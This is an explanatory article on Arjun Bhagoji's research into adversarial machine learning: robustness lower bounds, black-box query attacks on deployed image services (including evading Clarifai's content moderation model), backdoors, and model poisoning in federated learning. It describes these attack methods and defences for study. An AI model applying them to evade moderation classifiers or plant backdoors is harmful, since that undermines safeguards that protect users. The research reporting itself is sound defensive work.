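# Arjun Nitin Bhagoji on the limits of adversarial robustness and machine learning security

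## Who Arjun Bhagoji is and what adversarial robustness means

Arjun Nitin Bhagoji is an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay who studies how machine learning systems fail when someone deliberately attacks them. A machine learning system, or model, learns a task from examples. Given many photographs labeled "stop sign" or "speed limit", for instance, it learns to label new ones. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers while an opponent tampers with its inputs. Most of Bhagoji's work on the subject concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes.

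He studied electrical engineering at IIT Madras from 2010 to 2015 and wrote his thesis on quantum error-correcting codes. He did his PhD at Princeton from 2015 to 2020 under Prateek Mittal, whose group works on the security of machine learning. Bhagoji's curriculum vitae also lists two summers elsewhere that led to papers. In 2017 he worked with Dawn Song at Berkeley on attacks against models whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, and in 2018 he worked with Supriyo Chakraborty at IBM on training spread across many machines. He moved to the University of Chicago in September 2020, first as a postdoctoral researcher with Ben Zhao and Nick Feamster and later as a research scientist. He left in January 2025 and joined IIT Bombay in February. Two of his current grants, both running from 2026 to 2031, fund work on the fundamental limits of robustness and on models that stay robust over time.

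Some of Bhagoji's research involves no attacker. At Chicago, he and his collaborators used machine learning to detect internet censorship and to keep forecasts for a cellular network accurate as conditions changed. In *Research Statement*, he groups all of this work under reliability and uses the attacker as a mathematical stand-in for bad conditions in general, including accidentally mislabeled data. A model that performs well when someone chooses the worst conditions should also perform well when similar conditions arise by chance.

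### Attacks after training and during it

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and changes an input to the finished model. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. Princeton Engineering's *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks*, a 2019 feature on Mittal's group, describes how the researchers made fake restaurant signs with extra, graffiti-like splotches of color that a traffic-sign recognition system took for stop signs.

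A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training, and corrupts the data or updates the model learns from. For example, navigation services learn about congestion from the phones of people on the road. Someone who sends false traffic reports can distort the routes a service later recommends without breaking into its computers.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err when a chosen trigger appears. For example, an office door's face-recognition lock might work properly for months, then open for a stranger wearing a particular style of earrings, because someone slipped doctored photographs into the training set. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this because their photographs don't include those earrings. Emily Wenger, Bhagoji and others carried out a version of this attack on facial recognition, with triggers that included sunglasses and earrings.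 Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) include it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, and write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs.

Federated learning gives attackers another opportunity. It trains one shared model from updates that many participants compute on their own data. For example, when a phone keyboard learns to suggest the next word, each phone adjusts a copy of the model to its owner's typing and sends only the adjustment to a central server, which combines it with thousands of others. The messages stay on the phone, which keeps them private but also prevents the server from inspecting them. A dishonest participant can therefore send an altered update that isn't based on any data, which is called model poisoning.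 Bhagoji told Princeton Engineering that attackers aim to ensure that "data of their choice is classified in the class they desire".

### Threat model, budget and robust loss

Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker may want to make a system useless, extract private information from it, or make it produce particular wrong answers. The last of these is the attacker's aim in most of Bhagoji's papers. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers.

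Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case. In *Research*, an overview on his website, Bhagoji complains that most attacks "make unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's capabilities", and gives white-box access as his example. Both views can be right, because white-box attacks help an engineer learn how badly a system could fail, but a company that offers a model through a public interface also needs to know what a stranger could do with that interface alone.

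Evasion also requires a limit on how much the attacker may change an input. Without one, an attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with a photograph of a speed limit sign, and a classifier that answered "speed limit" would be correct. This limit is called the budget, and it is measured by a chosen distance. For images, researchers often use the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which caps the change to any single pixel value, or the $\ell_2$ distance, which caps the straight-line length of the whole change, so that the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Both are imperfect stand-ins for whether a person would still recognize the same thing, since a driver may well notice paint on a restaurant sign and still know what the sign is.

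Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, combine the attacker, the data and the classifier in one formula:

$$L(N,P,h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in N(x)}\ell(h(\tilde{x}),y)\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $x$, $y$ | a natural input, such as a photograph, and its true label |
| $P$ | the distribution that labeled examples come from |
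| $N(x)$ | the neighborhood of $x$: every input the attacker can turn $x$ into |
| $\tilde{x}$ | the input the attacker picks from that neighborhood |
| $h$ | the classifier, which assigns a label to any input |
| $\ell$ | the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one |
| $\max$ | the attacker's choice of the most damaging input available |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | the expected value, an average over examples drawn from $P$ |

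With a distance $d$ and a budget $\beta$, the neighborhood is $N(x)=\{\tilde{x} : d(x,\tilde{x})\le\beta\}$. $L$ is the robust loss, a classifier's average loss when every input is changed in the worst way the budget allows. A robust loss of 0.3 means that for 30% of examples, the classifier is either already wrong or an attacker can make it wrong. With a budget of zero, the attacker can't change the input, so the robust loss equals the ordinary error rate. A bigger budget enlarges every neighborhood, so the robust loss of a fixed classifier cannot decrease as the budget grows.

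Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number. Class A has examples at 1 and 2.5, class B has examples at 3.5 and 5, and all four are equally likely. A classifier that labels anything above 3 as B makes no mistakes. But an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move the example at 2.5 up to 3.1 and the one at 3.5 down to 2.9, so that both are misclassified. The other two examples are too far from the boundary to cross it, so the robust loss is 2/4. Moving the boundary to 3.2 protects the example at 2.5 and lowers the loss to 1/4.

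No classifier can do better than that. The attacker can turn both 2.5 and 3.5 into 3, and whatever label a classifier gives to 3 will be wrong for one of them. The lowest robust loss any classifier can reach on given data against a given attacker is called the minimum robust loss, and here it is 1/4.

### The cycle of attack and defense

According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers were fooling spam filters with altered messages by 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an efficient method for attacking neural networks and simpler models. The method uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. An attacker with access to the model changes the input in that direction in small steps, staying within the budget.

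Researchers then proposed many defenses. Some cleaned up the input before classifying it, some combined several models, and some tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote in 2019 that stronger attacks had made most of these defenses ineffective. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defenses. Several defenses failed because they hid the gradient that attacks relied on without removing the damaging inputs. Attackers still found those inputs by using an approximate gradient.

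This kept happening because robust loss includes a maximum over everything the attacker could do, while an experiment with a particular attack finds some damaging inputs, not necessarily the worst ones. The measured error rate is therefore at most the true robust loss on the same examples, and may be far below it. A defense can look strong because the attacks used to test it were weak, until a better attack raises the measured error rate.

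Adversarial training came out of this cycle as the standard empirical defense, meaning that researchers trust it because it has survived testing, not because of a proof. At each step, the developer attacks the current model to produce altered training examples, then trains the model to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation because every step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also prepares the model for the attack the developer chose, and a real attacker may use a different one.

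In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues listed adversarial training as one of three resilient approaches. The other two offer guarantees. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and returns the model's most likely answer, but it typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that no permitted change alters the answer, but it scales poorly to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues still considered resisting evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

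Bhagoji worked on both attacks and defenses before he questioned the contest between them. Menrva Books (2020), a bookseller, reproduces the abstract of his Princeton thesis, *The Role of Data Geometry in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The first part develops attacks that need only query access, and the second develops defenses that describe each input with fewer numbers. The third part moves from the "attack-defense arms race" to the limits on what any classifier can achieve. Four years later, in the abstract of a talk at IIT Madras, *Towards Robust and Reliable Machine Learning*, Bhagoji (2024) wrote of test-time attacks, "I step away from this arms race".

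### Three positions and the record behind them

In line with that remark, Bhagoji holds that some error under attack is unavoidable, whichever classifier the defender picks, and that researchers can compute how much. He and his co-authors calculate this error using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. He also thinks researchers should study attacks that a real attacker could carry out, such as by paying for queries to a public service or controlling a few participants in federated learning. And he argues that security must include tracing a model's errors back to the poisoned data after an attack succeeds and updating the model's defenses when new attacks appear.

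Bhagoji himself divides the work slightly differently, into four "thrusts": realistic adversaries, limits that follow from the data, the behavior of particular kinds of model, and building reliable systems. The view about what comes after an attack appears partly in the last thrust and partly in his plans for the future, where he objects that existing methods are "either too expensive, lack generalization to new threats, or both".

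The minimum robust loss is calculated for an attacker who always finds the worst input within the budget. A stranger sending queries to a website may miss that input, and will then do less damage than the calculation gives. The minimum is a limit on what any defender can guarantee, not a forecast of what attackers will achieve.

Almost all of the evidence comes from joint work, since every paper that Bhagoji lists, apart from his two theses, has co-authors. His main collaborators on the limits of robustness are Daniel Cullina and Mittal. He worked with Chakraborty, Mittal and Seraphin Calo on model poisoning, and with Shawn Shan, Haitao Zheng and Zhao on tracing poisoned data. An opinion in one of these papers belongs to all its co-authors. This matters little for a theorem, which anyone can check, but more for a judgment about which attackers are realistic.

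Bhagoji gives his views without coauthors in his research statement, research overview, talk abstracts and course pages. All are short, and the first two are partly advertisements, as such documents usually are. In the statement, he writes "I introduced a new training-time attack called model poisoning" about a paper with four authors. In the overview, he credits the same work to "we" and again says that it came first. The course pages make no such claims and are a better guide to what he now thinks students should know. In his 2025 course, *Robust Machine Learning*, he groups failures of robustness, privacy and fairness as ways for a model to be unreliable. *Advances in Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Bhagoji, 2026) opens with a recap of poisoning and evasion, with two of his joint papers on the reading list, and then covers jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get a language model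 past its safety training.

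## Why some errors under attack are unavoidable, and how that limit is used to judge defenses

Bhagoji argues that some errors are unavoidable because of conflicts like the one between 2.5 and 3.5 in the earlier example. If an attacker can turn photographs of a cat and a dog into the same image, every classifier will get at least one of them wrong, no matter how well it is trained or how large the network is.

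Counting every such conflict in a dataset would overstate the minimum robust loss. If one odd-looking cat conflicts with ten dogs, the classifier can get all ten dogs right by misclassifying only the cat, so the ten conflicts force only one error. The count therefore has to use disjoint pairs, in which no example appears twice.

### From conflicting pairs to a minimum

In 2019 Bhagoji and colleagues turned this into a theorem about optimal transport. Take two equally likely classes, A and B, and pair every example of A with an example of B. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its two members identical and 1 otherwise. The transport cost $C$ is the lowest average cost of any such pairing, and Theorem 1 states that

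$$C(P_A,P_B)=1-2\min_h L(N,P,h)$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of the two classes and the last term is the minimum robust loss.

A fraction $1-C$ of the pairs conflict, meaning that an attacker can turn both members, such as a cat and a dog, into the same input. Every classifier gets at least one member of each of those pairs wrong, so its robust loss is at least $(1-C)/2$. The other part of the theorem is that some classifier achieves exactly this loss. For a finite dataset, this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. If the largest set of disjoint conflicting pairs has $k$ pairs, then removing some set of $k$ examples eliminates every conflict. A classifier can accept errors on those $k$ examples and classify all the others correctly under attack.

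For example, suppose class A has examples at 0, 2 and 4 on a number line, class B has examples at 5, 6 and 12, and all six are equally likely. Two examples from different classes conflict when the distance between them is at most twice the attacker's budget, because the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The minimum robust loss is the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed without using any example twice, divided by 6.

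| Budget | Disjoint conflicting pairs | Minimum robust loss | Transport cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 and 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1.5 | 4 and 6, 2 and 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 and 5, 2 and 6, 4 and 12 | 1/2 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the example at 4 conflicts with both 5 and 6, but it can only be in one pair. With a budget of 1.5, pairing 4 with its nearest neighbor, 5, would leave 2 and 6, which are too far apart to conflict. Pairing 4 with 6 instead lets 5 pair with 2. With a budget of 4, every example can be paired, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

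A classifier that predicts A below 3.5 and B above it reaches the minimum error of 1/6 for a budget of 1. The attacker can move the example at 2 to 3 and the one at 5 to 4, but neither crosses the boundary. The classifier gets only the example at 4 wrong.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of a theorem similar to Bhagoji's and worked out the best classifiers for several one-dimensional distributions. Dohmatob (2020), in *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*, credits Bhagoji's 2019 paper with the first bounds that apply to every classifier. Earlier theories derived a classifier's vulnerability from the mistakes it made without an attacker, so they didn't apply to a classifier that made none. Dohmatob also extended Bhagoji's theorem to more general attacks, for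 which the transport cost still gives a lower bound on the error, but not always an exact one. The bound is exact for attacks limited by distance if any two inputs have a midpoint, as any two images do.

### Why the best classifier depends on the attacker

The classifier with its boundary at 3.5 misclassifies the example at 4 even without an attack. Moving the boundary to 4.5 classifies all six examples correctly, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can now turn 4 into 5 and 5 into 4, so the robust loss rises to 2/6. The same happens to any classifier that labels both 4 and 5 correctly, so the defender has to choose between perfect ordinary accuracy and the lowest robust loss.

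Bhagoji and colleagues proved that this trade-off also arises when the two classes follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same spread and opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best attack slides each class toward the other by a fixed amount $z$, and the best classifier has a straight boundary. The minimum robust loss is $Q(\alpha^*)$, where $Q(\alpha)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\alpha$ and

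$$\alpha^*=\min_{\|z\|\le\beta}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the budget and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the data. The square root measures how far each class's mean remains from the midpoint after the attack, in units of that spread.

Suppose each input has one strong feature, with a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and sixteen weak features, with means of 0.5 and −0.5. All have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.5. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses all seventeen features and is wrong 0.2% of the time. Under attack, its error rises to 14.4% because it still relies on the weak features, whose means the attacker can shift to zero in both classes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is wrong 2.3% of the time without an attacker and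 6.7% of the time with one, and no classifier has a lower error under this attack.

The trade-off comes from a mismatch between the attacker's budget and the spread of the data. If the distance the attacker can move inputs in each direction is proportional to the data's spread in that direction, one classifier is best at every budget. Pixel budgets are unlikely to match the spread of real images this exactly, so a defender should expect to lose some ordinary accuracy, though the theorem doesn't quantify that loss.

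Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, bounded the number of training examples a learner under attack needs to get close to the best classifier in a given family. They used an adversarial version of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. For straight boundaries and the usual distance budgets, the adversarial version equals the ordinary one, but for other families it can be much larger or smaller. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when the guarantee must cover every possible data distribution. Their method trains many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their answers. For some distributions, robustness still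 requires extra examples.

### Trained models against the minimum

Bhagoji and his co-authors computed the minimum error for three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). In the 2019 tests, they took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7. They measured the $\ell_2$ distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, marked pairs within twice the budget as conflicts, and computed the best matching. They then adversarially trained neural networks and attacked them on the same images.

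The networks' error was above the minimum, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training failed to converge beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 3.8 lets an attacker turn 14 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. The paper suggests that training fails because the attacker can bring a large share of the images close to the boundary. But the data alone can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10, because later calculations for the same two classes show that the minimum error is zero up to a budget of about 4.

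The networks might also have missed the minimum error because they were trained to minimize something else. Developers can't train a network directly on its number of errors, because a tiny change to the network usually changes no answers and so gives no gradient to follow. Instead, they use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* by computing the minimum cross-entropy loss.

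They used a conflict graph, which has a point for each training example and a line between any two examples of different classes that the attacker can make identical. Let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier still gives to example $v$'s true label after the worst attack. If $u$ and $v$ conflict, the attacker can turn both into one input, and the probabilities of that input's two labels add up to 1. The minimum is therefore

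$$\min_q \sum_v -p_v\ln q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_u+q_v\le 1\ \text{for every conflict},\quad 0\le q_v\le 1$$

where $p_v$ is how often example $v$ occurs. An example without conflicts gets a probability of 1 and adds no loss. Two equally likely examples that conflict only with each other get 1/2 each, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 5, an adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.451 on its training images, compared with a minimum possible loss of 0.401. Training it on labels derived from the optimal probabilities reduced the loss to 0.419. The networks came closer to the minimum on cross-entropy than on the number of errors, so the training objective explains some of the earlier gap, but not all of it. One larger network had a measured loss of 0.387, which can't be its true robust loss because it is below the minimum. The attack used to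 test it probably missed some of the worst inputs, so comparing results with the minimum can help identify weak tests as well as weak defenses.

The network had a different problem on CIFAR-10, where it fitted its training images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. With a budget of 1, its loss on the training images fell to zero, matching the minimum, but under attack it classified only slightly more than half of new images correctly, barely better than guessing between two classes.

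*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which Bhagoji co-wrote, extended the method to more than two classes. Three examples from different classes can conflict in two ways. Suppose a cat, a dog and a fox are equally likely. If the attacker can turn all three into one image, any classifier will be wrong at least two-thirds of the time. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that recognizes which two are possible and guesses between them will be wrong only half the time. The conflict graph therefore needs links that join groups of three or more examples as well as pairs.

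The number of groups grows very quickly. On ten-class CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with groups of three. With groups of four, it hadn't finished after a day. At small budgets, the larger groups had little effect on the computed bound. With a budget of 3, adding 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four left it unchanged. Dai and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the minimum, which was close to the lower bound at small budgets.

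Trained models were much further from the minimum loss when there were more classes. On a three-class version of CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships), adversarial training couldn't get the robust loss much below 0.6 at a budget where the minimum was close to zero. Random guessing would give 0.67. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. Models with mathematical guarantees did badly too. With a budget of 1, the best one for ten-class CIFAR-10 had a loss of 0.6, against a minimum of zero. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because examples that can't be verified are counted as errors.

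In his research statement, Bhagoji describes the limits as "a benchmark for practitioners". If a model's error is already near the minimum, a better training method can't lower it much further. Only a weaker attacker or different data, such as a second camera angle, could do that. If the minimum is too high for the job, no classifier will be safe enough against that attacker. A large gap between a model's error and the minimum means the data don't rule out a better classifier, but knowing this doesn't provide a way to find one. Dai and colleagues say their paper doesn't try to close the gap. They did try leaving out the training images that even the best classifier gets wrong, and the loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.57 to 0.64.

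### Objections to the minimum as a yardstick

These minimums come from finite samples, but a deployed model receives inputs from the whole population. On average, the minimum on a sample is no higher than the minimum on the population. This is because the best classifier for the population has an average loss over many random samples equal to the population minimum, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample. So when a model's error on new images exceeds the sample minimum, some of the gap may be impossible to close.

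The papers give evidence of this effect. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the minimum rose as they added images. With artificial Gaussian data, they found that the gap between sample and population was small in 2 dimensions and larger in 100. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. On three MNIST digits with a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues got a minimum of 0.088 from 1,000 training images per class and 0.110, about a quarter higher, from the full training set.

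The best reply to the sampling problem is that most of the comparisons use the training images. The minimum can be reached exactly on those images, and trained networks still miss it, so that gap is real. Dai and colleagues also computed the minimum for 1,000 test images per class and got 0.077, close to the figure for the same number of training images. This suggests that the estimate is fairly stable from one sample to another, but because both samples are the same size, it doesn't show how far either estimate is from the population minimum. The sampling problem therefore weakens the claim that models could do much better on new data, but not the claim that some error is unavoidable, because the population minimum is probably higher than the computed one.

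A more serious objection to Bhagoji's position is that the minimum error is zero at many of the attack budgets researchers care about. In the 2021 tests, it stayed at zero up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the 2019 paper found that the minimum error on CIFAR-10 was zero until the attacker could change every pixel by more than a fifth of its full range. Defenses at the time had only worked for changes of up to a tenth. Models still make errors at these small budgets, and conflicts between images can't explain those errors.

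Bhagoji could fairly answer that a minimum error of zero is useful to know. It means that the images in the sample are far enough apart for some classifier to get them all right, so the errors must come from the networks, how developers train them, or having too few examples to generalize from. But it also means that his first position has little bearing on ordinary image attacks. Unavoidable error appears in these tests only when the attacker can blend a 3 and a 7 into one picture, which a person might not be able to label either.

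Language models raise a different difficulty. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that attacks on these models are less clearly defined than small changes to images, and that defenses are harder to evaluate. Someone trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous advice can type anything at all. There is no original message to stay close to, and people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful. (Whether distance budgets describe real attackers even for images is a question for the next section.)

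The theorem requires a set of inputs that the attacker can reach from each example. This set could be a list of paraphrases, so it doesn't have to be defined by a distance. The argument about the cat and the dog also applies to text. If a worried parent and a poisoner send a chatbot the same question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a filter that sees only the question can't answer the parent and refuse the poisoner. Calculating how much error is unavoidable is much harder, because someone would have to list the rewordings available to each person and decide which requests the filter should refuse. Bhagoji and his co-authors have done the calculation for images, where a distance defines the changes available to the attacker and the labels give the correct answers.

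## What a realistic attacker can do to deployed and federated systems

Bhagoji considers white-box access unrealistic because companies that sell access to a model let customers send inputs and read outputs, but not inspect the model itself. He therefore measured what more limited attackers could do. In two studies from 2018, one attacker could only query a trained model, and another controlled a single participant in federated learning.

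### Attacks through a public interface

An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the gradient from its outputs, as Bhagoji, He and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018). They assumed that the model returns a probability for each class, as several commercial services did at the time.

Suppose a moderation service gives a photograph a 0.900 probability of showing drugs. The attacker brightens one pixel slightly and the probability rises to 0.902, then darkens it and the probability falls to 0.898. Darkening that pixel therefore helps the attacker. Repeating this for every value in the image gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

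$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{g(x+\delta e_i)-g(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $g$ is the score the attacker wants to change, $x_i$ is one value in the image, $e_i$ selects that value and $\delta$ is the size of the nudge.

Each value requires two queries, so one estimate for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, requires 6,144. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) puts the figure at 536,406 for a color image 299 pixels square. Bhagoji's team reduced the number by nudging random groups of eight values together, which gives a coarser estimate. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave any wrong label.

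| Attack | Queries per MNIST digit | Success | Queries per CIFAR-10 photo | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, each value separately | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| Many steps, each value separately | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
| Many steps, groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |

The attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range on MNIST and about 3% on CIFAR-10. A white-box attack with many steps also succeeded every time, so an attacker who could make 8,000 queries to these models gained very little from access to their internals.

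Adversarial training helped when it used a many-step attack, but it helped about equally against attackers with full access to the model and those who could only query it. On MNIST, the white-box attack succeeded 11.0% of the time and the best query attack 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 57.3% and 54.6%, and the defended network classified 79.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.4% for the undefended one.

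The team then tried the method on Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, using around 200 queries and a minute per image. They fooled its model for detecting "not safe for work" images on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), but they chose the images themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often the attack would work in general. They also attacked Clarifai's separate content moderation model. In the one case they describe in detail, the model had labeled a photograph of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, they had altered the photograph so that the model labeled it "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, though a person would still recognize it.

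The simplest countermeasure is to return less precise answers. If the service in the earlier example rounds to two decimal places, 0.902 and 0.898 both become 0.90, and changing the pixel seems to have no effect. When Bhagoji's team rounded the outputs of undefended models this way, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time. But rounding also affects honest customers, and some attacks don't need probabilities at all. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge fooled two other Clarifai models, for brands and celebrities, using only the final decision (*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2017). According to Bhagoji's team, that method can take 1.2 million queries per image, so rounding makes an attack require many more queries but doesn't rule it out.

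Gradient estimation was the best of the query methods the team tested. But according to a later review, *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), methods that don't estimate gradients tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially one that limits the change to each pixel, as the team's did.

### Earlier attacks on commercial services

In his research statement, Bhagoji wrongly calls this paper "the first to demonstrate the impact of adversarial examples on deployed, real-world systems". In February 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the altered inputs. Those models belonged to the researchers' own accounts, so one could argue that nobody relied on them. That objection does not apply to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial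 Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), which reported, more than a year before Bhagoji's preprint, that altered images fooled Clarifai's own public classifier.

Both of the earlier teams built their adversarial examples on substitute models and relied on the target making the same mistakes. Bhagoji's team needed no substitute. Their preprint, *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, makes a narrower claim than the research statement does. They write that nobody had tested the two earlier query-based attacks on neural networks against a real-world system. Even so, the preprint is dated 27 December 2017, the same month as the work by Brendel and colleagues on Clarifai.

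Bhagoji also claims in his research overview that the work was the first to show that query access could make an attacker as powerful as one with white-box access. His own paper makes this doubtful, because it reports similar success rates for an earlier, independent attack by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues. The clearer advance was in needing fewer queries, since Chen's method used 67 to 192 times as many.

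### One dishonest participant in federated learning

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one participant out of 10 or 100, including its data, its training and the update it sends. The attacker receives the shared model whenever the server selects that participant, but can't see the updates the others are about to send.

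The attacker's goal was to make the shared model label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker while still working normally on other pictures. Princeton Engineering suggested that a company might use such an attack to promote its product over a rival's. Averaging the participants' updates weakens the attack, because with ten participants each update counts for a tenth of the result, and the nine honest participants are training the model to label sandals correctly. The attacker compensates by making its own update larger.

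With ten participants, the shared model misclassified a picture of a sandal with a confidence of 0.63 after two rounds, 0.93 after three and 0.99 after four. These figures are for that one picture and don't measure a success rate over many. The model still converged with good accuracy on other images. Ordinary data poisoning failed completely in the same setup, even when the attacker put 1,000 mislabeled copies of the sandal in its training data, because averaging diluted their effect.

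The attack worked less well in other tests. On census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the basic attack cut overall accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. A more careful version kept accuracy at 84%, but the model's confidence in the wrong answer was only about 0.7. In a test with 100 participants, the server picked ten at random each round. The planted error sometimes vanished in rounds when the server picked only honest participants, but it was present at the end of training.

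A server could catch the basic attack by checking how accurate each update is or how much it differs from the others. Standard federated learning did neither, and the researchers also built a stealthy version that passed both checks in almost every round. They then tested two replacements for averaging. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbors, and it chose the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each model parameter, and the sandal was still misclassified with confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The stealthy version failed against the median.

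Krum and the median were designed to stop attackers from ruining a model altogether. An attacker who wants one wrong answer from an otherwise good model can send updates that look much more like those from honest participants.

### Who introduced model poisoning

Bhagoji writes that he was the first to show that model poisoning is possible. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues released *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* in July 2018, four months before his preprint, and described model poisoning in it as "introduced for the first time in this paper". They later added that Bhagoji's team had proposed a modification of their algorithm. Bhagoji and colleagues call the two projects "concurrent and independent".

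Bagdasaryan's team published first, so Bhagoji's claim doesn't hold as he states it. His team may still have worked independently. They did the research during his summer at IBM in 2018, so they may well have started before they saw the other paper, but the published record isn't enough to tell.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues replace the whole shared model near the end of training, and one participant selected in one round was enough to plant a backdoor that worked every time. They say that Bhagoji's attacker has to take part in every round and can change the label of only one image. The test with 100 participants partly supports them, because the error faded between the attacker's turns, but the attack still worked when the attacker wasn't selected every round. Bhagoji's team also reported some success with ten target images, and answers that replacing the model doesn't work until training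 has nearly converged.

### How many participants an attacker could control

The 2020 survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* describes the attacker in Bhagoji's study as "a very restricted adversary". The attacker is restricted in that it works alone and can't see other participants' updates, but it is also one of only ten participants, or 10% of the system. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that shares like this are wildly unrealistic for the systems that companies run.

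Shejwalkar and colleagues use the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. Some attack papers assume the attacker controls 25% of participants, which would mean 250 million phones. To send altered updates, an attacker has to break into each device, avoid anti-malware software and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who could do that at scale would probably find it more profitable to steal passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 0.01% of participants for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Even 0.01% of Gboard's users would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device they quote.

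They then tested attacks within these limits. On a dataset of handwritten characters, model poisoning by 0.01% of participants cut the accuracy of an undefended system from 83.4% to 73.4%. With existing defenses, poisoning by even 1% of participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Clipping, which shrinks any update above a fixed length, is one of the defenses that needs the least computation, and it worked about as well as more elaborate ones.

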